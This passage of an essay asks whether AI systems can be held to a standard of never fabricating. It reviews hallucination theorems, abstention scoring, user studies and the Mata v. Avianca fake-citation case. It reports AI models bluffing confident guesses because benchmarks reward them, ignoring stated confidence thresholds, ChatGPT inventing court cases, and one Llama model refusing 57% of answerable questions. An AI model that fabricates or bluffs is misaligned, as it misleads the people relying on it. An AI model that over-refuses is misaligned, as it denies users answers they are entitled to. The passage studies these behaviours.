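hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and the hallucination rate is the share of all responses that are hallucinations when questions come up as often as they do in the training text. For a billion examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ, or about 19% minus the miscalibration. With a million examples, the 19% falls to about 8%. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can keep its hallucination rate to roughly the singleton rate, so for large amounts of data the bound is close to the best possible.

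The theorem fits the errors that people see. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because both appear many times in the training text, but they do badly on a date that appears only in one obituary. Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on very simple language models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were hallucinations rose from about 0% to about 50%. They also reduced hallucination by deliberately making a model less calibrated. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

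Models also make errors unrelated to rare facts. In 2025 OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time, when the correct answer is 1. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes them poor at counting letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out one letter at a time and got it right. Older programs that chose each word using only the previous two couldn't use the first word of "She lost it and was completely out of" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". They therefore had to be wrong at least half the time on that sentence and the same sentence beginning with "He". Later models don't have this limitation, so an error that is inevitable for one design can be avoidable for another.

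### Models that don't imitate their training text

The bound applies to calibrated models, which here means models whose outputs match the source of the training text in a certain statistical respect. Suppose 10% of the answers to birthday questions in that text are "I don't know", and a model gives that reply every time. The model gives the reply a probability of 100%, so δ is 90%. The bound is then 20% minus 90%, which is negative, so the theorem sets no minimum hallucination rate for this model. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure can likewise be miscalibrated in this sense, even if it judges its own confidence perfectly.

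Kalai and Vempala say their result does not mean that hallucination is inevitable. OpenAI says it is inevitable only for base models, which have been through pretraining and nothing else. Its counterexample is a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The later training that reduces a chatbot's hallucinations can also reduce its calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining, but less so after the later training.

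Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration isn't enough to prevent hallucination. They call a model innovative if it ever produces a statement that was not in its training data, and they prove that an innovative model will almost certainly hallucinate. Suppose there are a trillion statements the model has never seen, and at most a million of them are true. If the model can't tell which ones are true, any new statement it makes has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being right, whether it always guesses the same statement or spreads its guesses over many.

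This result is more general than the earlier one, but it assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, since a model that has learned addition can compute that 14,159 + 26,535 is 40,694 and not 40,695, even if it has seen neither claim. Das and Srivastava also define truth by the source of the training data, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain is a hallucination. They suggest that feedback on a model's outputs could reduce hallucination without preventing the model from generating new statements.

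Invented sources are the best-known kind of fabrication, and these theorems give little reason to think they are inevitable. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so the title of a book or article usually appears in many places. Kalai and Vempala conclude that models don't have to invent references for statistical reasons. They conclude the same about errors in summaries, because a program can check a summary against the original and remove whatever doesn't match. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references anyway because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does, which would make invented court cases an engineering problem.

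### Answering everything or making no mistakes

A system that is allowed to abstain can avoid false answers, which leaves the question of how much it can still answer. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers systems that reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" to questions in mathematics. If abstaining is forbidden, some answers must be wrong, because no program can correctly answer every case of certain well-defined yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given computer program will ever stop running.

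Imamura shows that no computer program can always give a reply and also correctly answer every question that a standard set of axioms for arithmetic settles, even if it may abstain on the others. Some statements follow from the axioms, some contradict them, and some do neither. The program would have to say "yes" to every statement in the first group and "no" to every statement in the second, but could give any reply to the rest, including "I don't know". If a program could do this, its "yes" answers would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, and logicians proved decades ago that no computation can do that.

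A program can get around this if it is allowed to run forever. It searches through all possible proofs and outputs "yes" if it finds a proof of the statement or "no" if it finds a proof of the opposite. But if neither proof exists, the search never ends, and the user can never tell whether an answer is still coming.

The theorem doesn't apply to simpler parts of mathematics. In arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, a program can in principle answer every question correctly. The theorem also doesn't prevent a system from answering any finite list of questions correctly, because a program can store the answers. It therefore has little bearing on a chatbot that answers questions about case law or train times. Imamura notes that the theorem is a worst-case result, not an estimate of how often real systems hallucinate.

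Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, find a similar trade-off for systems that write text. Their learner is given examples of valid statements and has to produce new ones. The full set of valid statements is one of a possibly infinite list of candidates, but the learner isn't told which. Earlier work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan had shown that a learner can always eventually stop making errors, but their method achieves this by restricting the learner to a shrinking part of the valid statements. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists of candidates, a large class of models, including those that predict the next word, can't both avoid errors and remain able to produce every valid statement.

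The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees false statements labeled as false. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining could be crucial. The impossibility thus applies to learning only from correct examples, which is roughly what pretraining does, and not to language models in general.

*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) has a more pessimistic result. It allows a learner to make errors forever as long as they stay below a certain rate, and proves that for some collections of candidates no learner can keep the rate below 100%. But such collections must be uncountable, meaning too large to arrange in a list, even an infinite one. All the sets of statements that a computer program could specify fit in an infinite list, so this result covers only very strange cases.

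### A world that keeps changing

Bowen Xu rejects the diagonal argument but still thinks hallucination is inevitable, because intelligent systems have to work in an open world, where the future may not resemble the past and nobody can list all the tasks in advance. No amount of past experience guarantees that a generalization will hold. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and concludes that it always will be, until the day it is slaughtered.

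He distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. One is an error of memory, in which the model's output contradicts something in its training data. Developers can in principle correct this. The other is an error of generalization, in which the model draws a wrong conclusion about a new case, and he thinks no amount of data can rule this out. Adding a second model to check the first would not solve the problem, because the checker would also encounter cases that were not in its training data.

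This is a philosophical argument about induction, not a theorem about language models, and it applies equally to people. It shows that a system can't be certain of its predictions. But a system can make a prediction without presenting it as fact. The turkey would not have been wrong to say that food would probably come tomorrow.

Bowen Xu replies that nobody wants a machine that only repeats what it has memorized. A machine told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. That is a fair objection to a machine that abstains on everything new. But this answer follows with certainty from the two statements, so a machine could give it without any risk of hallucinating. The difficult cases are those where a conclusion is likely but not certain, and a system can then give the conclusion with an estimate of how likely it is.

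The open world is a more serious problem for the broad demand that AI never state a falsehood. A chatbot may rely on a newspaper report that turns out to be wrong, or on a law that parliament repealed an hour ago, and nothing available to it would reveal the mistake. The demand that AI never fabricate is easier to meet, because a system can notice that it has no source for a claim without knowing everything about the world.

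Together, the theorems rule out a system that answers everything without error, but not one that avoids errors by leaving some questions unanswered. The second premise is therefore true only if a useful model has to answer nearly everything, and many useful tools don't. A legal research program that finds nine of ten relevant cases is still worth having. The premise is more plausible for a general chatbot, because people ask it about almost anything and expect an answer.

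### Whether a duty has to be possible

Philosophers call the first premise "ought implies can" and often trace it to Immanuel Kant. It explains why nobody blames a lifeguard for failing to save a swimmer ten kilometers away. Even if the principle is true, it doesn't rule out every version of the demand. For example, any company can obey a rule against releasing systems that fabricate by not releasing one. Such a rule might still be foolish, since it would deprive people of useful products.

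Some philosophers reject the principle that "ought implies can". Walter Sinnott-Armstrong described a man who promises to meet a friend at six o'clock but goes to a five o'clock film at a cinema too far away for him to arrive on time. Once the film has started, he can't keep the promise. It still seems right to say that he ought to meet his friend, and the friend can complain. A defender of the principle would say that the man's duty was to stay away from the cinema, so he is to blame on either view. A company is in a similar position if it designs a chatbot to answer every question and then excuses the chatbot's errors by saying that such a chatbot can't avoid making things up.

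The political philosopher David Estlund is willing to accept that duties must be possible, but he objects that people often confuse what they can't do with what they won't do. In one of his examples, a man dumps his garbage by the side of the road and explains that he is too selfish to stop. His selfishness may make him very unlikely to change, but it doesn't release him from the duty to stop. Estlund uses this distinction to defend demanding theories of justice against the complaint that people will never live up to them.

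Estlund's distinction applies well to AI companies. A company that says it can't eliminate fabrications may mean that no known method would do it, or that the methods would make its product slower, more expensive or less willing to answer, and customers would leave. Only the first is an inability. Commercial pressure is a real obstacle, and common tests that reward models for guessing make it worse, but a company can resist it. Estlund doesn't conclude that governments should plan as if everyone will do their duty. A regulator who expects companies to fall short may need a different rule from the one companies ought to follow.

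### Each error avoidable, all errors not

In 1965 the logician David Makinson described the preface paradox. An author checks every statement in her long book, so she has good reason to believe each one. In the preface she writes that some errors surely remain, which is also reasonable, since long books nearly always contain mistakes. But she now believes every statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false, and these beliefs can't all be true.

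If a book contains 1,000 statements and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. The author should be very confident of any particular statement but still think the book probably contains an error.

Makinson's paradox is about belief, but the same problem arises for duties. Suppose a reader finds a wrong date in a book. The author could have avoided that mistake by checking the date again, and the same may be true of each of the other mistakes in the book. It doesn't follow that she could have avoided them all, because she had limited time and didn't know where they were.

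Both sides of the argument about zero can be partly right. An opponent can say that a perfect record is too much to ask of a system that gives millions of answers. A defender can point to any single fabrication and say that a check would have caught it, so it should not have happened. These claims conflict only if a duty to avoid each error implies a duty to avoid them all. Bernard Williams questioned that inference in ethics in 1965. Someone who rejects it can hold a company to account for every fabrication without claiming that the company could have avoided them all.

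The comparison with the author has a limit, because she has to check her statements one by one and her attention runs out, while a program doesn't get tired and can apply a single rule to every case of a certain kind. A legal research tool that checks every citation against a database will show no invented cases unless a bug or a false entry lets one through. Avoiding all invented citations is therefore not much harder than avoiding one. The author's excuse is better suited to facts that no database lists, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, but a system can say that it doesn't know those.

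## The case for requiring AI to say when it does not know

None of the theorems about unavoidable errors rules out a system that says "I don't know". Some people therefore think it is fair to demand that AI systems admit uncertainty, but not that they never make errors. On this view, a wrong date from a chatbot isn't necessarily a failing, since good reference books contain wrong dates too, but the chatbot must not state a date as fact when it has little basis for it.

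### Negligent falsehoods

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard of this kind in *Truthful AI*, a year before ChatGPT appeared. They think perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, so they ask AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods" instead. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognized this.

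The definition refers to likelihood because the people enforcing a standard don't always know what is false either. The acceptable risk depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds. Even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true could break the standard if its wording suggests much greater certainty.

The feasibility condition protects a system from blame for what it could not have known. Someone judging a false statement would consider what information the system had, how well AI systems of the time could understand the topic, and what standard of evidence the subject requires. The standard therefore becomes stricter as AI improves. A chatbot that repeats a hoax it had no means of detecting has not been negligent. Inventing a birthday is harder to excuse. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though OpenAI had told it to answer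 only if it knew. A program that asked twice and compared the answers would have caught the problem.

Evans and colleagues also considered requiring AI systems to say only what they believe. They decided this would not be enough by itself, because nobody can reliably tell what a model believes, if it believes anything. Training might also reward a system for coming to believe convenient falsehoods, which it could then state honestly. Their standard applies to what a system says, regardless of why it says it, so it avoids the dispute over whether a chatbot can have intentions.

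They acknowledge that a system which says nothing passes their test, and they tell developers to aim for useful answers as well. A system may also stay silent without explaining why. They wanted systems to be open about the limits of their knowledge, as part of a wider ideal they call broad truthfulness, but they considered that ideal too vague to enforce. A rule that AI must say when it doesn't know would therefore go slightly further than their standard.

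### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Chatbots often guess when they could abstain. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use, most of which give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model that has never seen a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Under this scoring, guessing is better than abstaining on any question where the guess has some chance of being right.

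OpenAI compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. Model A admits when it is unsure, and Model B guesses instead. Model B ranks higher because it matches Model A's score and gains a few points from lucky guesses. Students who bluff on exams benefit in the same way. They later learn outside school that admitting uncertainty has value, but developers evaluate language models mainly with exams.

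Test scores influence AI models because developers use the scores to choose training data, compare designs and decide which version to release. If a test scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, a technique that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know" doesn't raise a model's score, and it lowers the score if it also withholds some correct answers. Companies care a lot about their rankings. *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools*, an article in the Columbia Journalism Review, cites a study of one popular leaderboard. The study found that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google privately tested many versions of their models and released scores only for the best.

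Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found only one that gives any real credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that test, WildBench, may favor bluffing. It uses language models to grade responses to real users on a ten-point scale. An "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

They also show the effect by comparing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the other 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, because it abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

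This argument is convincing about what the tests reward but weaker as an explanation of why chatbots hallucinate, because nobody has changed the scoring across the industry and seen how developers respond. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy, so a company can accept a worse score. OpenAI nonetheless argues that adding a few more hallucination tests won't be enough, and that the main scoreboards have to stop rewarding lucky guesses.

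### What an error should cost

The usual remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, an idea that Kalai and colleagues trace back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero, which happens when

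p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. The table gives t for several penalties, along with the expected score for a model that is 80% sure of its answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Correctness threshold (t) | Expected score when 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it if the penalty for an error is 3 points, but abstain if the penalty is 9. As the penalty grows, the confidence needed to answer approaches 100%. Demanding zero errors amounts to setting an infinite penalty, under which a model should abstain even when it is 99.99% sure.

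A confidence threshold doesn't rule out fabrication. With a threshold of 90%, a legal research tool may cite a case that it rates 92% likely to exist, and about 8% of such citations will be wrong. Anyone who thinks an invented case is unacceptable will object. If the tool can't look the case up, it could warn the reader that the case may not exist. It would then meet the zero-fabrication requirement even if the case turned out to be imaginary.

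One weakness of penalizing wrong answers in tests of language models is that the models, unlike most students taking an exam, usually aren't told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" tests, which include the scoring in the question. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer, the model should abstain when it is less than 75% likely to be right. This is equivalent to deducting 3 points for a wrong answer when a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0. If there is no penalty, the model is instructed to make its best guess.

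Telling models in the question whether to guess removes the unfair advantage of a model that always guesses. When OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and o4-mini were both told to guess, GPT-5-mini abstained on only 1.5% of SimpleQA and answered 21.8% correctly, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower under ordinary scoring because it had withheld guesses, some of which would have been right.

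Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a chatbot to be. Even a model that perfectly follows stated penalties for errors has to estimate the stakes when nobody states them. An invented expansion of an acronym usually matters less than an invented weight limit for an elevator. Organizations with particular needs can assess some of these stakes themselves, and CJR recommends that newsrooms design "fail tests" around the tasks they care about most.

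### An experiment with two attempts

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would favor a simple method for reducing hallucinations. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, one of which asks in what years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. The four models were Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Under the method, a model independently answers each question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it says "I don't know".

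The share of questions a model answered incorrectly is the difference between its published average scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1. The first score is the share answered correctly, and the second is that share minus the share answered incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.43 without the method, so it answered about 28% of questions incorrectly. The table applies this calculation to all four models under ordinary questions, which don't mention the scoring. Because the published scores are rounded, the shares of wrong and missing answers may be off by about a percentage point.

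| Model | Correct, without → with the method | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% |

The method reduced errors by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. For every 100 questions, Gemini gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a correct one does good. GPT-5 gave 7 fewer correct answers and 30 fewer wrong ones, so for GPT-5 the method is worthwhile even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

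When the questions stated the scoring, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5 from 0.18 to 0.30 and Gemini from 0.46 to 0.55. With no penalty, it raised Gemini from 0.71 to 0.73, but this comparison slightly favors the method. Abstaining has no benefit when errors aren't penalized, so the researchers changed the method to have the model pick the better of its two answers instead.

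Telling the models about the penalty helped even without the method. GPT-5 scored only 0.05 at a penalty of 1 when the question didn't mention the penalty. As the stated threshold rose, the models abstained more in all cases but one.

They still didn't abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the method, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the question had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, so these error rates don't describe everyday use, but the overconfidence is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to judge when to answer.

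### Lost answers and added computing

When AI systems abstain, users lose some correct answers. Under the two-attempt method, the share of questions Gemini answered fell from 99% to 70%, and about a third of the answers it withheld were correct. Other systems withhold much more. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one large Llama model had the lowest hallucination rate on a factual test in HalluLens when only attempted answers were counted, but it wrongly refused 57% of the questions it could have answered.

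A system that admits it isn't sure can still give its best guess and suggest where to check. Someone trying to remember a film's name will probably want the guess, but someone calculating a drug dose may not. A confidence threshold can determine when the system stops presenting an answer as fact, and what it offers below it can depend on the user.

Another objection, which Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made in 2025, is that systems that assess their own uncertainty need much more computation because they have to consider several possible answers. The two-attempt method does need three calls to the model, compared with one for an ordinary answer. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, or roughly 3 cents per question for each model and scoring rule. At that price, a chatbot answering 100 million questions a day would cost about $3 million a day to run.

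Checking responses by generating more than one answer to each question would be expensive for a free chatbot, but a law firm could easily afford it, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs far more than thousands of checks. A company could also use the method only for questions that call for a specific fact and skip it for requests such as birthday poems. There are cheaper methods too, including some that read signals inside the model while it prepares a single answer.

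### What users prefer

A company might reply that its customers would rather have a confident answer. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024), in *Fool Me, Fool Me*, found some support for this. They showed American online workers pairs of ChatGPT responses about events too recent for the model to know. They told participants that ChatGPT admitted it might not know in one response and gave false information in the other. The 71 participants chose the false response about 70% of the time. A second group, who also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, chose the false response 68% of the time.

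Yet the same participants rated accurate answers as more important than confident ones, and some commented that admissions of ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more. They earned 50 cents for about three minutes' work and had no use for the information. Their choices may reflect which response looked better on the screen more than what they would want from a doctor.

Nahar and colleagues ran a larger study in February 2026 with 599 Americans, who each rated 18 responses from what looked like a live AI system. The responses included correct answers and hallucinations, and most participants also saw two or four refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. Hallucinations fell in between, even though people rated them less accurate than the correct answers. A bare "I'm unable to answer that question" averaged 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a short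 reason, such as a lack of relevant information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were common.

Participants' overall opinion of the system was about the same whether it refused or not, except that people who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused. This weakens the commercial objection, since someone can be annoyed by a refusal without thinking less of the product. But the study measured opinions after a single session of about 17 minutes, so it can't show whether people would stop using the system over several months.

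Nahar and colleagues also found that refusals didn't lead people to trust the remaining answers more. They take this as a sign that users don't automatically see caution as good judgment. The study's design suggests a simpler explanation. Half of the answers were false in every version, however often the system refused, so refusals didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and participants had no reason to trust them more. A system that declined to answer the questions it would otherwise get wrong might earn more trust.

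People who use AI for their work also disagree about how useful it is for AI to say "I don't know". *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports what users of AVA, an assistant for research on policy and development, thought of such replies. One user called a reply like this "half of the answer to what I am looking for". Another said that if it kept happening, he was "just going to go and use Google".

Even if people strongly prefer confident answers, that would not justify giving them false ones, because they often can't tell which answers are false. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true and false claims from language models were equally persuasive to people who began unsure of their position. Most people began unsure. Participants gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

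User preferences also matter because developers train models on them. If people rate a plausible guess above an admission of ignorance, training on their ratings teaches the model to guess. To prevent this, developers would have to check the facts in an answer before treating a favorable rating as a sign that the answer is good. Changing how public tests are scored would not be enough.

### Models that misjudge what they know

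Requiring a model to answer only when it is 90% sure is useless if its confidence estimates are wrong or don't affect what it does. Research from 2026 found both problems.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, up to 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models still answered almost everything. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer changed very little.

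The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold formula to each model's stated confidence. This improved all ten models' scores on that exam at high penalties. GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. But no model reached zero, the score for abstaining every time, because they were all far too confident. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful estimates of their uncertainty but fail to act on them, though on these questions the estimates were also poor.

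A model may abstain more often without getting better at judging when to do so. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studied 12 versions of small open models. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a confidence threshold of 75%. The models were responding to the wording and ignoring the threshold. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

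Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to judge this themselves, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it. They are much smaller than the leading models, which did respond to thresholds in the SimpleQA experiment. Still, the result should warn regulators against taking a high abstention rate as proof of honesty.

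*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied the internals of ten models to find out why they answer questions that have no answer. A language model processes a question in a series of layers before it produces the first word. The researchers measured how much each component pushed the model toward answering or abstaining, and found that typically about 5% of the components drove the decision. Components in earlier layers built up a push toward answering, and others in later layers pushed back, often too weakly to reverse it. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

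The model often contained the information needed to make a better decision about whether to answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read the signals from these components and make that decision. Its choices were correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Strengthening the components that favored abstention did not work, even when the researchers multiplied their output by 1,000.

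Other evidence suggests that models' confidence has some influence on what they do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) compared the confidence four models stated with a separate, calibrated measure of their confidence. The two overlapped only partly, but each helped predict when a model would abstain.

The best reply to the objection is therefore to place the duty on the whole system and the company behind it, which can add a separate check if the model's own judgment is poor. This fits the definition of a negligent falsehood, because an extra program that takes little compute could often have detected that the answer had no basis. But when Moon set an external threshold using one collection of questions and applied it to another, the check did worse at a threshold of 75% than the single line about abstaining. A company would therefore have to test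 its check on the kinds of questions its users ask.

### Answers too vague to be wrong

A system can also satisfy a rule about uncertainty by hedging everything. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model that always answers incorrectly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

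Scoring can discourage the emptiest hedges. If a grader counts a reply that commits to nothing as an abstention and gives it zero, a system that hedges every answer this way scores no better than one that always abstains. Reporting coverage alongside errors would also expose such a system. Replies such as "I would guess 1912" are harder to grade because they fall between an answer and an abstention. Kalai and colleagues admit that their three categories of correct, incorrect and abstaining are deliberately simple and leave such replies out.

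A vague answer is sometimes the most honest one. OpenAI contrasts a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and Adam Kalai's birthday is in autumn. A model that has good evidence for the season but not the day should give the season, which rules out three quarters of the year. "Sometime between January and December" would be just as true but would rule out nothing. A sensible rule would require the most specific claim that the system can make with confidence above the threshold.

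A notice under every response that AI can make mistakes is accurate, but it doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, because it appears beside correct and false ones alike.

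## The case for holding AI to the standard of human professionals

Some people argue that AI systems shouldn't have to be perfect, because nobody demands perfection from the people who would otherwise do the work. Doctors misread scans and newspapers print corrections, yet patients and readers still rely on them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of this comparison at the company's first developer event in May 2025. He said it depended on how one measured, but he suspected that models hallucinate less often than people, and "in more surprising ways". According to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, he was arguing that hallucinations would not stop Anthropic from building AI with human-level intelligence. Madhyamam Online reports that he also mentioned the mistakes people make in politics and the media.

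His evidence was weak. Business Today (2025) reports that he cited internal tests in which Claude 3.5 did better than people on structured factual quizzes. People usually answer quizzes from memory, while professionals can look things up, so these results don't show that a model would outperform professionals at their jobs. He also counted any confident error as a hallucination, which groups a misremembered date with an invented court case, though the professions treat these very differently.

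The comparison with professionals still matters because rejecting a tool can also do harm. Suppose radiologists miss 10 of every 100 cancers on a type of scan, and a program misses 7. A hospital that rejects the program because it isn't perfect will miss three more of every 100 cancers. Rejecting a program also wastes money if it does routine work as accurately as staff for less. In Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), AI researcher Sanders says people should use generative AI twice as much as they do. That advice is good only where the tool is better than the alternative, which someone has to measure for each task.

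Sometimes the alternative to AI is no professional help at all. In the New York appeals court ruling *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier*, Fisher (2026) writes that generative AI could improve access to justice, particularly in rural areas. For someone who can't afford a lawyer, even a fairly unreliable chatbot might be better than nothing, but that person is less likely than a lawyer to notice a case the chatbot has invented.

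### Errors of judgment and inventions

For most errors, the professional standard is reasonable care. In English medical law, the classic test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy after doctors gave him no muscle relaxant and did little to hold him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants or restraint. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors in the field accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords added that the accepted practice must also withstand logical analysis.

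The American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence more generally as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Under either test, a doctor who misreads an ambiguous scan may owe nothing, even if the patient dies.

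Professions are much less forgiving of invention than of honest error. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and they expressly exclude honest error. A chemist who misreads an instrument can publish a correction, but one who makes up the readings may lose her career. Newspapers routinely correct misspelled names without anyone resigning, but the writer Jonah Lehrer resigned from The New Yorker in 2012 after admitting that he had made up quotations from Bob Dylan.

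This second tier takes some account of a person's state of mind, so it isn't quite a rule of zero. The US research rules cover only people who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A scientist who unknowingly publishes data that a trusted colleague made up has not necessarily committed misconduct.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the best-known legal case about AI fabrication, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for cases showing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Judge Castel wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up". Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited them. LoDuca had read it for flow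 and grammar but had not looked up any of the cases.

Schwartz did look up one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He thought it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Two weeks after the filing, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers neither withdrew the document nor explained it. When Castel ordered them to produce the opinions, LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation. He then submitted texts that ChatGPT had written. Castel called the legal analysis in the *Varghese* opinion "gibberish". The opinion first describes a lawsuit over one man's death, then switches to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

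Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database, records that he also made them write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and he noted that courts don't punish lawyers for legal statements that are merely incorrect. But federal rules require a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing, and he found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith. He wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had told the truth soon after Avianca's first objection.

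A footnote in Castel's opinion supports this. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in a brief, then noticed and corrected the error. Castel called this an innocent mistake.

### What the courts punish

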